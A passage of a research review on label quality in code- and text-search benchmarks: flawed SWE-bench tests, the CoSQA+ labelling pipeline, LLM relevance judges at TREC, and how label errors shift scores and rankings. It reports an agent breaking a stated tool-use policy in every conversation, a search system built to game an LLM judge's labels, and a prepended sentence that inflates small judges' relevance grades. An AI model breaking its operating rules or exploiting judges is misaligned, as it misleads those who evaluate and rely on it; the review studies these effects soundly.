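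They found inadequate tests in 23 tasks from Lite and 26 from Verified, or 36 different tasks in total because some belong to both subsets. They also identified 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had counted as correct, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified. The actual number may be higher, since GPT-4o's tests won't have exposed every mistake.

Another fault was in the software that reads the test logs. When a test's name and result were on different lines, the software could mistake a comment such as "Regression for #9362" for the name. With a corrected version, Yu and colleagues identified 64 wrongly accepted patches in Lite and 79 in Verified. A label can therefore be wrong even when the test is sound and runs properly, because a program misread the result.

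The method can't find false rejections, because it starts from patches that passed the original tests. OpenAI found that some of SWE-bench's original tests were too specific or unrelated to the reported problem, so they could reject correct patches. It tried to fix this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that 93 professional developers helped to screen. The 26 tasks with inadequate tests show that the screening still missed some tests that accept incorrect patches.

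Replacing the tests with a model that reads the patch would probably be worse. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared three model judges' verdicts with test results for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The more capable the agent, the more often the judges accepted its failed patches. Eight configurations of a second agent, OpenHands, showed the same pattern, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 between capability and false acceptance.

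Stronger agents may make mistakes that are harder to see, as the strong models did in CodeJudgeBench. Faulty tests could also produce this pattern. If some tests reject correct patches, a larger share of a strong agent's "failed" patches could be correct, and a judge would be right to accept them. Li treats the tests as a reference standard, not as the truth, and had not yet done a human review of the patches.

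### A check of the final state

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications for agents that operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. An agent's answer is the state in which it leaves the computer, rather than a piece of code. Programs check that state by reading saved files, an application's internal database or a browser's debugging interface, with an average of 6.9 checks per task.

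Such a program can check details that a screenshot may not show. If the task is to bookmark a page in a folder called "Recipes", a screenshot may show that the page is bookmarked but not which folder it's in. The browser's database records both. Wei and colleagues found that their programs agreed with human verdicts more closely than a model judge did, especially when success depended on such details.

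A model agent wrote the checking programs, so they could have had bugs. To find them, another agent attempted about 15 fairly easy tasks in each application, and a model judge and the checking program assessed each result separately. When they disagreed and the program seemed to be at fault, the system revised the program and ran it again on the same final state. This process would not catch a mistake that the judge and the program shared.

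Partial credit can hide how often a model fails to complete a task. GPT-5.4 passed an average of 88.4% of the checks per task but completed only 68.3% of the tasks. A binary label should therefore be 1 only if every check passes. The benchmark contains only tasks whose outcome a program can inspect, so its results don't show how well the method would work on other tasks.

### When does a combination work better?

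Two of these studies tested a model alone, execution alone, and the two combined on the same examples. The model-alone results in the table are for GPT-4o comparing two SQL queries and GPT-4 comparing two commands.

| Examples | Model alone | Execution alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries (Kim and colleagues) | 76.5% | 81% | about 93.5% |
| Bash commands (Westenfelder and colleagues) | 76% | 82% | 95% |

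The two studies found similar results on different tasks. In both, execution was somewhat more accurate than the model, and combining them was more than ten points better than using either alone. Execution supplies the actual output, which models often fail to predict from code. The model can then decide whether a difference in format or column order matters for the request.

A model judge adds less where the specification fixes the output, as in most contest problems, or where the expected result is a particular error. It could even overrule a correct test result. In OpenComputer, the model helps debug the checking programs, but only the programs determine the final result.

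CoSQA+ also combines execution with a model, but without a reference. Its arbiter is given the output of a passing test, which may bias it toward accepting the function. Gong and colleagues could borrow an idea from FLEX by hiding that output and asking the arbiter only whether the test covers what the query asks for. Testing this on the 1,000 human-verified pairs would show whether it reduces false acceptances.

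## What can execution not settle?

Running a test can't show what a searcher meant by a vague query, and it doesn't help when there is nothing to run.

### Queries with more than one meaning

The CoSQA+ query "slice every 5 items python" could be a request for the first five items of a list, for every fifth item, or for groups of five. Suppose the candidate is this function:

```python
def take(items, n):
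    return items[:n]
```

With `items = list(range(12))`, which holds the numbers 0 to 11, each meaning leads to a different test:

| Meaning | Test | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five items | `assert take(items, 5) == [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]` | Passes | 1 |
| Every fifth item | `assert take(items, 5) == [0, 5, 10]` | Fails | 0 |
| Groups of five | `assert take(items, 5) == [[0, 1, 2, 3, 4], [5, 6, 7, 8, 9], [10, 11]]` | Fails | 0 |

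Each test is correct for the meaning it checks, so running the tests doesn't settle the label. The first meaning fits the word "every" badly, so 0 is the better label, but that conclusion comes from reading the query. The other two meanings are ambiguous too, since every fifth item could also be `[4, 9]` and a function that makes groups could drop the two leftover items.

The function is a simplified version of a real candidate, which appears to return the first *n* items of a sequence. Gong and colleagues write that when a query is ambiguous, their generator picks one plausible meaning to test. The generator handles each pair separately and sees the candidate before writing the test, so it could pick different meanings for different candidates, perhaps whichever meaning fits the code.

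Elsewhere they apply a more generous rule. For the query "text removing illegal charcater in python", they show eight functions that remove or replace different things, including non-ASCII characters, punctuation and characters that file names can't contain. They count all eight as matches because each fits some meaning of "illegal". By that rule, `take` would get a 1 whichever test the generator wrote.

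Longer task descriptions can be ambiguous too, although most code generation benchmarks assume a single intended meaning (*Clarity Is Not Assumed*, 2026). Problem 154 in HumanEval asks whether a second word, or any rotation of it, appears inside the first. The description doesn't specify what should happen if the second word is empty. In Python, `b in a` is true for an empty `b`, but a program that tries each rotation in turn has none to try and returns false.

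In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated this description into formal specifications. Of the 22 valid translations, 13 were equivalent to each other, and a vote would have chosen "true" for the empty word. When the researchers used two different languages to guide the translation, specifications guided by the same language mostly agreed, but one language's set favoured "true" and the other's favoured "false". Agreement between several attempts is therefore weak evidence that a description has only one meaning.

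### Ten labelling failures

Gong and colleagues analysed ten cases that they describe as false acceptances or false rejections by the pipeline, and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Cases | Example query | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | 3 | "python fabric verbose logging" | Fabric is a library for running commands on remote computers, but the test only checked logging in general. |
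| Human annotation error | 3 | "python string to cstr" | People accepted a function that produces JSON, a text format for data, when the query was about strings in the style of the C language. |
| Misunderstood intent | 2 | "how to get encoding type in python" | The candidate finds the encoding of a file, but the pipeline took the query to be about encoding in general. |
| Test checks what the code does, not what the query asks | 2 | "how to change array of strings to list of strings in python" | The test also checked that the function splits text at commas. |

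Ten cases are too few to show how common each cause is, and Gong and colleagues don't explain how they chose them. Even if the ten were a random sample of the pipeline's errors, three cases out of ten would be consistent with a true share from 7% to 65%. The categories also overlap. The encoding query, for example, doesn't mention a file, so it could equally count as ambiguous.

They also conclude that the pipeline was sometimes right when the human label was wrong. Only one of their three examples clearly supports this. In that example, the pipeline correctly rejected the function for "python string to cstr", because JSON is not a C-style string.

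The label for the second example, "python print json tree", depends on how literally one takes "print". The function returns the tree as JSON text but doesn't display it. People labelled it 1 and the pipeline labelled it 0. A strict annotator would agree with the pipeline, but the searcher would only have to add a call to `print` to display the tree.

In the third example, the candidate for "how to get next month python datetime" adds a fixed number of seconds to a date, which can't work in general because months differ in length. According to the description of the case, both the people and the pipeline rejected it, so the example doesn't show a disagreement.

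The comma case may be a better example, although Gong and colleagues count it as a false acceptance. The function splits a string at commas, but given an array it appears to return `list(v)`, which is what the searcher wanted. CoSQA+ counts code as a match even if it does more than the query requires. The test checked irrelevant behaviour, but the pipeline's label of 1 looks correct.

Perhaps two of the ten cases, then, are clear mistakes in the human labels. If a fifth of the pipeline's 61 errors in the main evaluation were also the experts' mistakes, its measured accuracy would rise by about one percentage point. This is only a rough estimate because it rests on so few cases.

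### Code that is easy to test

CoSQA+ mostly covers code that is suited to testing. It kept only functions with an input and a return value, which left 653,994 of the 1,156,085 Python functions in CodeSearchNet, or 57%.

They defend the filter with a review of 1,995 functions. They judged 81% of the functions that have both an input and an output to be relevant to typical code searches, compared with 16% of the others. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the filter removed about 82,000 relevant functions, or 13% of the relevant ones.

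The loss is probably uneven, because a function that only displays something, saves a chart or sends an email often returns nothing. For the query "python print json tree", the filter may have removed the best answers before labelling began. The pipeline's accuracy on the remaining functions also doesn't show how well it would label the excluded ones, which would be harder to test.

Even the functions that passed the filter can be hard to run. Eight of the ten in the failure analysis depend on a class or another name from outside the candidate. For example, the logging function calls a method of its own object, so the generator has to invent the rest of the class. The missing code may not be why these labels were wrong, since Gong and colleagues don't report how many of the correctly labelled functions also depend on missing code.

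A function that uploads a file to an online storage service needs a network connection and an account. A test can replace the service with a mock, a small program that returns prepared responses. But if the model that writes the mock is wrong about how the service responds, a broken function can pass and a working one can fail. A person who knows the service could probably judge the function better by reading it.

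### When working code is not the best answer

Tests also rarely measure whether code is safe, readable or up to date. This function finds a user in a database:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    sql = f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"
    return db.execute(sql).fetchall()
```

A function that pastes a user's name directly into a database query can pass a test with the name "Ann", but someone could type text that changes the query and exposes other users' data. A test could check for this only if its writer thought of the problem. An experienced reader would notice it immediately.

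Some people searching for code don't need a finished function. Someone who types "python fabric verbose logging" may only want to know which setting turns on the log messages. Two lines from a tutorial could answer that, even though they do nothing useful when run alone.

The survey by Gong and colleagues suggests that this is common. Of the 200 respondents, 78% tended to look at several code examples when learning a new technology, and 70.5% often needed several to see how to use a programming interface. When asked about difficulties with search tools, 43% complained that code examples lacked a description of when to use them. CodeSearchNet's usefulness grades could reflect how clearly an example is explained, which a functional label does not measure.

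So a semantic judgement can be the right method for a benchmark that measures how helpful results are, but it is a poor substitute for execution when the label is supposed to mean that the code works.

### Relevance labels for text search

In text search there is usually nothing to run, so annotators have to read. Researchers disagree about whether models can replace people for this work. Much of the evidence comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs every year. Research groups submit search results for the same queries, and trained assessors at NIST label the passages.

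The strongest claim for models comes from Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. They compared the assessors with UMBRELA, a labelling tool based on GPT-4o, and concluded that its labels can replace human ones for measuring how well a whole system performs. People were stricter than the model, but the two sets of labels ranked the systems similarly. The measure of similarity was Kendall's tau:

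$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of systems in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Tau was 0.89, which means that the labels disagreed about the order of roughly one pair of systems in 18.

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) responded to an early version of this work and showed that much of the agreement came from separating good systems from bad ones, which is easy. Among the 15 best systems, tau was only 0.56. They acknowledge that this comparison is noisy because people had labelled results for only 27 queries. Two sets of human labels would probably also agree less about systems that perform almost equally well.

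Their other evidence is stronger. A team including Clarke had entered a system designed to exploit the model's labels. It collected results from 15 other searches, had GPT-4o judge them, and used those judgements to rank its own results. The system placed fifth using UMBRELA's labels and 28th using human labels.

Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA's labels to reorder its results. The systems improved when people judged them, so the labels were useful for searching, but they were no longer useful for evaluation. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human ones, and tau was negative among the top five.

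Soboroff, who also co-authored the study that recommends UMBRELA, argues more generally in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) that a benchmark labelled by a model can't show that a system is better than that model. Deciding whether a document is relevant is the same task for a search system and an annotator, so a better system loses points wherever it disagrees with the model. Human labels also limit what a benchmark can measure, but people are the ones the system is supposed to serve. The objection is weaker for labels based on tests, because running a function provides information that neither the search system nor a model reading the code had.

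Later studies haven't ended the dispute. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that a group of newer models again ranked whole systems much as people did but agreed with people less on individual queries. Some of the same people now work on both sides of the question. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), including Clarke and one of the researchers behind the UMBRELA study, propose tests for the harmful effects of model labels and safeguards for using them.

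Models that label text can also rely on its resemblance to the query. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They added one sentence to the start of passages that both people and the model had labelled irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence answered the question without using "goldfish" or "grow", and most models then gave the passage a middling grade. When the added sentence was the query itself, Gemma 3 4B gave most of the irrelevant passages the highest grade, while Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B were less affected.

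Larger models may resist this better, but they still disagree with people fairly often. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 5.5 with NIST's assessors on seven collections and found a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.48 and 0.68. Every automatic method they tested also ranked the ten best systems less reliably than it ranked all the systems.

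The same study does use execution, but in a different way. For each query, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three short programs that check every passage for words and phrases the model expects in a good answer. On three of the collections, the programs agreed with people about as well as Sonnet did, but on the one about COVID-19 they did much worse (0.51 against 0.68).

For the query "what is cold bridging", all three programs wrongly gave the lowest grade to a passage explaining that heat and cold travel across any part of a wall that isn't insulation, because it didn't contain the phrase "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge". Running these programs makes the labels cheap and repeatable, but it only applies the model's reading of the query and doesn't test the passage the way a test program tests a function.

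Whether model labels are good enough also depends on their purpose. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation*, used model labels to train search systems, not to evaluate them. Their models chose passages that would help answer the question, a stricter requirement than being on the same topic. Systems trained on these labels did slightly worse than systems trained on human labels when the test data came from the same source as the training data, and better when it came from elsewhere. Adding 20% of the human labels closed the gap on the original source.

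### Possible remedies

An annotation pipeline can handle an ambiguous code query by writing tests for each meaning. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses a prompt that makes a model list up to five meanings of a question and answer each one. The pipeline could list a query's meanings once, before it looks at any candidates, and then test all 20 candidates against the same meanings.

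Someone would still have to decide which test results count. If passing any one test is enough, wrong code gets more chances to pass. If three tests each accept 5% of wrong functions and their errors are independent, about 14% of wrong functions would pass at least one. Another option is to weight each meaning of a query by the share of searchers who intend it. If 10% of searchers who type "slice every 5 items python" want the first five items, `take` could get a label of 0.1. But nobody has measured that share, and a model's estimate of it would be another semantic judgement.

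Clearer queries would avoid the problem. When Gong and colleagues changed "python fabric verbose logging" to "python use fabric to verbose logging", the pipeline correctly rejected the general logging function. In a programming tool, the model can ask the user. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) describes ClarifyGPT, which generates several programs, checks whether they are consistent, and asks questions if it detects an ambiguity. The system in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) offers the user a conventional meaning and a plausible alternative before writing code.

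Neither method would work well for CoSQA+, whose queries come from old search logs. The people who typed them can't be asked what they meant, so whoever rewrites a query has to guess. Rewriting queries would also make the benchmark less realistic, since people do type vague queries. A consistency check can miss an ambiguity if all the programs reflect the same interpretation, as most of the specifications for HumanEval's problem 154 did.

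Letting the arbiter in CoSQA+ label a pair "undecided", as the screener already can, seems more practical. This would avoid some arbitrary labels, and people could review the undecided pairs.

It is difficult to know which labels need human review. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes the goal of leaving confident decisions to models and sending the rest to people. This requires a model to be less confident when it is wrong, but the four models that Yu and colleagues tested had an average confidence above 95% for both wrong and right answers when they gave yes-or-no labels.

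Better signals that a pair is undecided would be a test program that crashed during set-up, tests for different meanings of the query that gave different results, or experts who disagreed. But undecided pairs would probably be most common for vague queries, so a benchmark that dropped them would favour clear queries, just as the input-and-return filter favours testable code.

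## How do label errors change benchmark scores and rankings?

Label errors that affect every system equally usually lower the scores of good systems and shrink the gaps between systems, but they don't change the ranking. Errors that favour one system can reverse the ranking.

### When every system faces the same error rates

Suppose a share $P$ of a system's answers is correct. The annotator rejects a share $r$ of the correct answers and accepts a share $a$ of the wrong ones. The measured share of correct answers is then

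$$M = P(1-r) + (1-P)a$$

Suppose a system answers 80% of questions correctly ($P = 0.80$), but 10% of its correct answers get a 0 ($r = 0.10$) and 5% of its wrong answers get a 1 ($a = 0.05$). Of 1,000 answers, 720 of the 800 correct ones and 10 of the 200 wrong ones get a 1, so the system scores 73% instead of 80%.

The same formula can be written as

$$M = a + (1-r-a)P$$

Every gap between two systems is therefore multiplied by $1-r-a$, which is 0.85 here, and a true lead of 10 points becomes 8.5. The better system still scores higher as long as $r + a$ is less than 1. Statisticians call $1-r-a$ Youden's J. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a judge with a balanced accuracy of 95% preserves 90% of a gap, and one with 61% preserves 22%.

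With these error rates, scores are too high for systems that are right less than a third of the time. A system that is never right, for example, still scores 5%.

A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. If two systems are each correct about 80% of the time and answer separate sets of problems, detecting the same true difference between them takes about 70% more problems with these labels than with perfect ones.

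Gaps would shrink by about 7% if the CoSQA+ pipeline's 61 errors per 1,000 pairs were all false acceptances, and by about 23% if they were all false rejections. The actual shrinkage is probably larger, because these figures come from random candidates, and the functions that a search system ranks first may be harder to label.

### Recovering the true score

Solving the formula for $P$ gives

$$P = \frac{M - a}{1 - r - a}$$

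In the example, $(0.73 - 0.05)/0.85 = 0.80$. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to model judges.

The error rates come from an audit, in which experts label a random sample of the answers that the judge has labelled. Because the audit only estimates $r$ and $a$, the corrected score is uncertain even if the judge labels an unlimited number of other answers. If the audit contains $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ wrong answers, the 95% interval is approximately

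$$P \pm \frac{1.96}{1-r-a}\sqrt{P^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{m_1} + (1-P)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_0}}$$

In the example, an audit of 160 correct and 40 wrong answers gives a margin of 4.7 points. Without a judge, the 200 expert labels would give a margin of 5.5 points, so the judge reduces it by only 0.8 points. Lee and colleagues narrow the interval with a small pilot audit, which shows whether to spend the remaining expert time on correct or wrong answers.

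The saving would be much larger if one audit could serve many systems. The correction allows for systems with different shares of correct answers, but it assumes that $r$ and $a$ are the same for all of them.

### When one system's mistakes are easier to accept

Suppose system A is right 70% of the time and system B 66%. The annotator rejects 10% of the correct answers from both. A's wrong answers are mostly unrelated code, but B's are near-clones of correct code, which the annotator accepts five times as often as unrelated code.

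| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 70% | 66% |
| Correct answers rejected | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5% | 25% |
| Measured score | 64.5% | 67.9% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 70% | 74% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 70% | 66% |

System B, the worse system, now leads by 3.4 points. B overtakes A once the annotator accepts more than 15% of B's wrong answers. Using A's audit to correct both scores makes the comparison worse by increasing B's lead to 4 points.

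This can happen in a search benchmark even though the labels are fixed in advance, because systems return different functions. A system that often ranks near-clones first will benefit more from false acceptances.

In Li's study of coding agents, the share of failed patches that a judge accepted varied by agent, from 2% to 69% for GPT-6 Sol and from 7.5% to 95% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Li also compared 20 pairs of related agent versions, using three judges for each pair. In 11 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's results led to a different conclusion from the tests. In eight of those 11, the judge's results showed an improvement but the test results were inconclusive. No judge's results confidently favored a version that the tests showed to be worse.

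Li had GPT-5.5 re-examine a sample of patches, without seeing the test results, to check whether faulty tests explain why false acceptance is higher for stronger agents. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests on 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. Faulty tests therefore probably don't explain the pattern, although GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges.

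Li did find a confident reversal among customer-service agents. On retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 9 points when judged by the final state of the shop's database, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points. Under the written policy, agents were not allowed to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The database check doesn't test for this, but GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 32% of the Claude conversations that it rejected but the database check passed. In those cases GPT-6 Sol applied a stricter standard than the benchmark, so its verdicts were wrong only if the final state is all that matters.

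### How corrected labels changed a leaderboard

Human labelling errors can also favour some systems. Jin and Zhu ran 16 text-to-SQL agents on 100 BIRD questions before and after correcting the annotations. The table shows some of the largest changes in rank:

| Agent | Rank with original labels | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
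| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%. The rank correlation between the original and corrected rankings was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The original ranking on these 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on BIRD's full development set, so a benchmark's rankings can be consistent and still be wrong.

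Some of CHESS's gain came from correct answers that had originally been marked wrong. On 12 questions, correcting only the reference query changed its result from wrong to right, and on 11 of them its original query matched the corrected reference. In five of the 12, the annotator had forgotten to exclude duplicates from a count. Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, had made the same mistake on two of those five questions and lost credit for them after the correction.

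Label errors caused only some of the movement. Jin and Zhu also rewrote 19 questions and corrected the background information for 17, which gave the agents clearer instructions. With only 100 questions, agents with similar scores can also easily change places.

### Correcting each system separately

Auditing one version of a system and reusing its error rates for the next saves expert time, but when Li tried this on the coding agents, the average error in the comparisons rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and the result was worse in 59 of 60 cases. The correction divides by $1-r-a$, which was typically between 0.19 and 0.38 for the judges, so it magnified any difference in error rates between versions by a factor of roughly three to five.

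In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) gives an extreme example from the biology questions of a general-knowledge benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate when Mistral Large was the judge. A correction with shared error rates increased the apparent deficit to 33 points.

A safer method, PPI++, starts from expert labels on each system's own answers. Let $Y$ be the share of audited answers that the experts accept, $M_{\text{audit}}$ the share of the same answers that the judge accepts, and $M_{\text{all}}$ the share it accepts in the whole test. The estimate is

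$$\hat{P} = Y + \lambda\,(M_{\text{all}} - M_{\text{audit}})$$

For example, experts might accept 62% of the audited answers, while the judge accepts 66% of them and 68% of all answers. The audited sample was then probably slightly harder than the whole test, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the estimate rises from 62% to 63%. The method chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the uncertainty, so a poor judge has little effect on the estimate.

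On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and treating a clear difference between the rates as a warning. That check isn't sufficient. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, the error rates didn't clearly differ, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

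Using a judge saves little expert time when two systems perform similarly. With 80 tasks labelled for both versions of a coding agent, Li's 95% intervals were 14.9 points wide from the test results alone and 14.2 points wide when PPI++ combined those results with the judge's output. If tests are available, running them on more tasks makes more sense than correcting a judge.

### Missing positives and ranked lists

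In a search benchmark, a missing positive works like a false rejection, because the scoring rule counts every unlabelled function as wrong. Its effect depends on the function's rank and the benchmark's measure.

Mean reciprocal rank considers only the first function labelled 1. Mean average precision (MAP) considers all of them. For a query with $R$ functions labelled 1, the average precision over the first $k$ results is

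$$\mathrm{AP@}k = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{Prec}(j)\,\mathrm{rel}(j)$$

$\mathrm{rel}(j)$ is 1 if result $j$ is labeled 1 and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{Prec}(j)$ is the share of the first $j$ results labeled 1. MAP is the mean of average precision over all queries.

Suppose a query has three working functions, and a system ranks them second, third and fifth. The reciprocal rank is $1/2$, and the average precision is

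$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{3}{5}\right) \approx 0.59$$

The table shows how one wrong or missing label changes these scores.

| Labels | Reciprocal rank | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Working function in second place has no label | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Working function in fifth place has no label | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Wrong function in first place is labelled 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

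A label error near the top of the ranked results can matter far more than one further down. Mean average precision (MAP) is better suited to queries with several answers, but it is no less vulnerable to missing labels.

Missing positives are likely whenever a dataset treats each function as an answer only to its own query. Gong and colleagues found that in CoSQA+, 36.7% of the functions that match any query match at least two. The true share is probably higher, because they labelled only 20 candidates per query. Some new benchmarks are still labelled this way. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) has 3,413 questions about code for a business-software platform, each with one official answer, and acknowledges that this can underestimate a system's quality.

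CoSQA+ reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. For each query, it labels only 20 of its 132,952 functions, or about 0.015%. Three embedding models, CodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5+, chose those 20 together. When each model chose 20 by itself, only 13.5% of CodeBERT's choices, 16.4% of UniXcoder's and 8.8% of CodeT5+'s were among the labeled 20. The rest of their choices would get no credit even if they worked.

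This may partly explain the low scores on CoSQA+, where CodeBERT, the best of eight search methods, has a MAP of only 0.164. Models that helped choose the candidates could also have an advantage. CodeBERT narrowly beat four more recent embedding models, but UniXcoder and CodeT5+ did worse than all four, so any advantage was too small to put those two ahead.

### Relabelling the top ten results

*Hidden Positives*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports that relevant results in code search are often not labeled as relevant. It used a strong model to label results in six widely used benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, between 44% and 87% of the items the model considered relevant were missing from the original labels.

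Their remedy is to have one model judge relabel every system's top ten results with the same prompt. This holds every system to the same standard and gives credit for working functions that the original annotators never saw.

The judge only reads the code, however, so its own false acceptances also count as missing positives. Suppose a benchmark's labels are complete, with one correct function per query that always appears in the top ten. If a judge accepted 90% of these functions and 8% of the other nine results, 44% of the results it accepted would count as missing positives, although none were. To reach 87%, it would have to accept about two thirds of the wrong functions. The upper end of the range is therefore good evidence of missing positives, at least by the judge's standard of relevance, but the lower end is weaker evidence.

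Near-clones are a particular risk because, as Kapoor and Khan found, search systems often rank them above working functions. Suppose a working function is third, behind two near-clones, and the judge accepts each near-clone 25% of the time, independently. The judge then has a 44% chance of accepting at least one, which would raise the reciprocal rank from 0.33 to 0.5 or 1. Bugs the judge missed were also the most common cause of false acceptances in the sample that Crupi and colleagues examined by hand, accounting for 37%.

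Using models both to select training data and to judge results can also inflate scores through a shared bias. *Hidden Positives* also used a smaller model to select 193 million matching pairs of text and code, and trained search models on them. The largest of these beat the strongest competitor by an average of 3.5 points on mean reciprocal rank when a language model judged the results. If the model that selected the training data and the judge both favour code that resembles the query, the trained systems could learn this preference and score higher because of it. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns of this kind of circularity in text search. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) found a related bias in search models used as judges, which rated their own rankings highest, followed by those of models from the same family.

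Relabelling can also help in text search. In *Rank1* (2025), a new model initially scored badly on an old benchmark because it found many documents that nobody had labelled. When the researchers labelled them, 86.8% of those found by one version of the model were relevant, and the penalty disappeared.

Labels written by models can restore a ranking of systems even when many of the labels are wrong. *One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation* (MacAvaney and Soldaini, 2023) started with one known relevant document per query and used models to label the rest. The models often disagreed with people, but the best methods ranked systems much more reliably than the single labels did. *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation* (Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin, 2024) kept only 10% of the human judgements and used GPT-3.5 to fill the gaps. The resulting ranking correlated with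 the original at an average Kendall's tau of 0.92.

*Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?* (Abbasiantaeb, 2024) found that mixing human and model labels strongly favoured or penalised new systems, depending on which model filled the gaps. The effect grew with the share of missing labels. If the model marks results as relevant more readily than people did, a new system benefits because the model labels more of its results. Relabelling everything with one judge, as *Hidden Positives* proposes, avoids this particular bias.

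The effect of label errors also depends on the measure used to compare systems. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of document search in Brazilian Portuguese, found that model judges marked too many documents as relevant. Their labels were still usable for comparing systems by mean reciprocal rank, but not by the share of relevant documents in the top ten.

For code, the pipeline could run tests on newly found pairs. Gong and colleagues suggest this but warn that it could take a lot of computation. At their original price, labelling the top ten results for every CoSQA+ query would cost at most about $130 per system, and less for later systems that return some of the same functions. The screener would still label most pairs by reading, but the pipeline could send near-clones straight to testing.

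### Does training on CoSQA+ show that its labels are better?

Gong and colleagues also compared the datasets by training search models on each. They tested the models on 399 pairs, covering 95 queries, from CodeSearchNet's human-labelled set.

| Measure | Model | Trained on CoSQA+ | Trained on CoSQA | No extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRR | CodeBERT | 0.966 | 0.939 | 0.952 |
| MRR | UniXcoder | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.891 |
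| MRR | CodeT5+ | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.794 |
| MAP@10 | CodeBERT | 0.938 | 0.900 | 0.935 |
| MAP@10 | UniXcoder | 0.926 | 0.912 | 0.828 |
| MAP@10 | CodeT5+ | 0.928 | 0.910 | 0.737 |

CoSQA+ gave better results every time, but some of the differences are tiny. With 95 queries, moving one correct function from second to first place raises MRR by 0.005, which is more than CoSQA+'s advantage for UniXcoder or CodeT5+. The MAP gains are larger, at 1.4 to 3.8 points, and Gong and colleagues take them as a sign that CoSQA+ teaches models to find several answers.

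The experiment is only indirect evidence of label quality because the datasets differ in other ways. The training portion of CoSQA+ has roughly 70,000 matching pairs, more than three times the total number of pairs in CoSQA. It also has different functions and often several answers per query. Any of these differences could improve a search model even if the labels were no more accurate. In addition, the test labels are human judgements of usefulness, so a model could score well without learning to distinguish working code from near-clones.

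A fairer experiment would train the same search model twice on the same CoSQA+ pairs, once with labels from a model that only read the code and once with labels from the full pipeline. Testing both versions on ExecRetrieval would show whether the pipeline's labels help it rank working code above near-clones.
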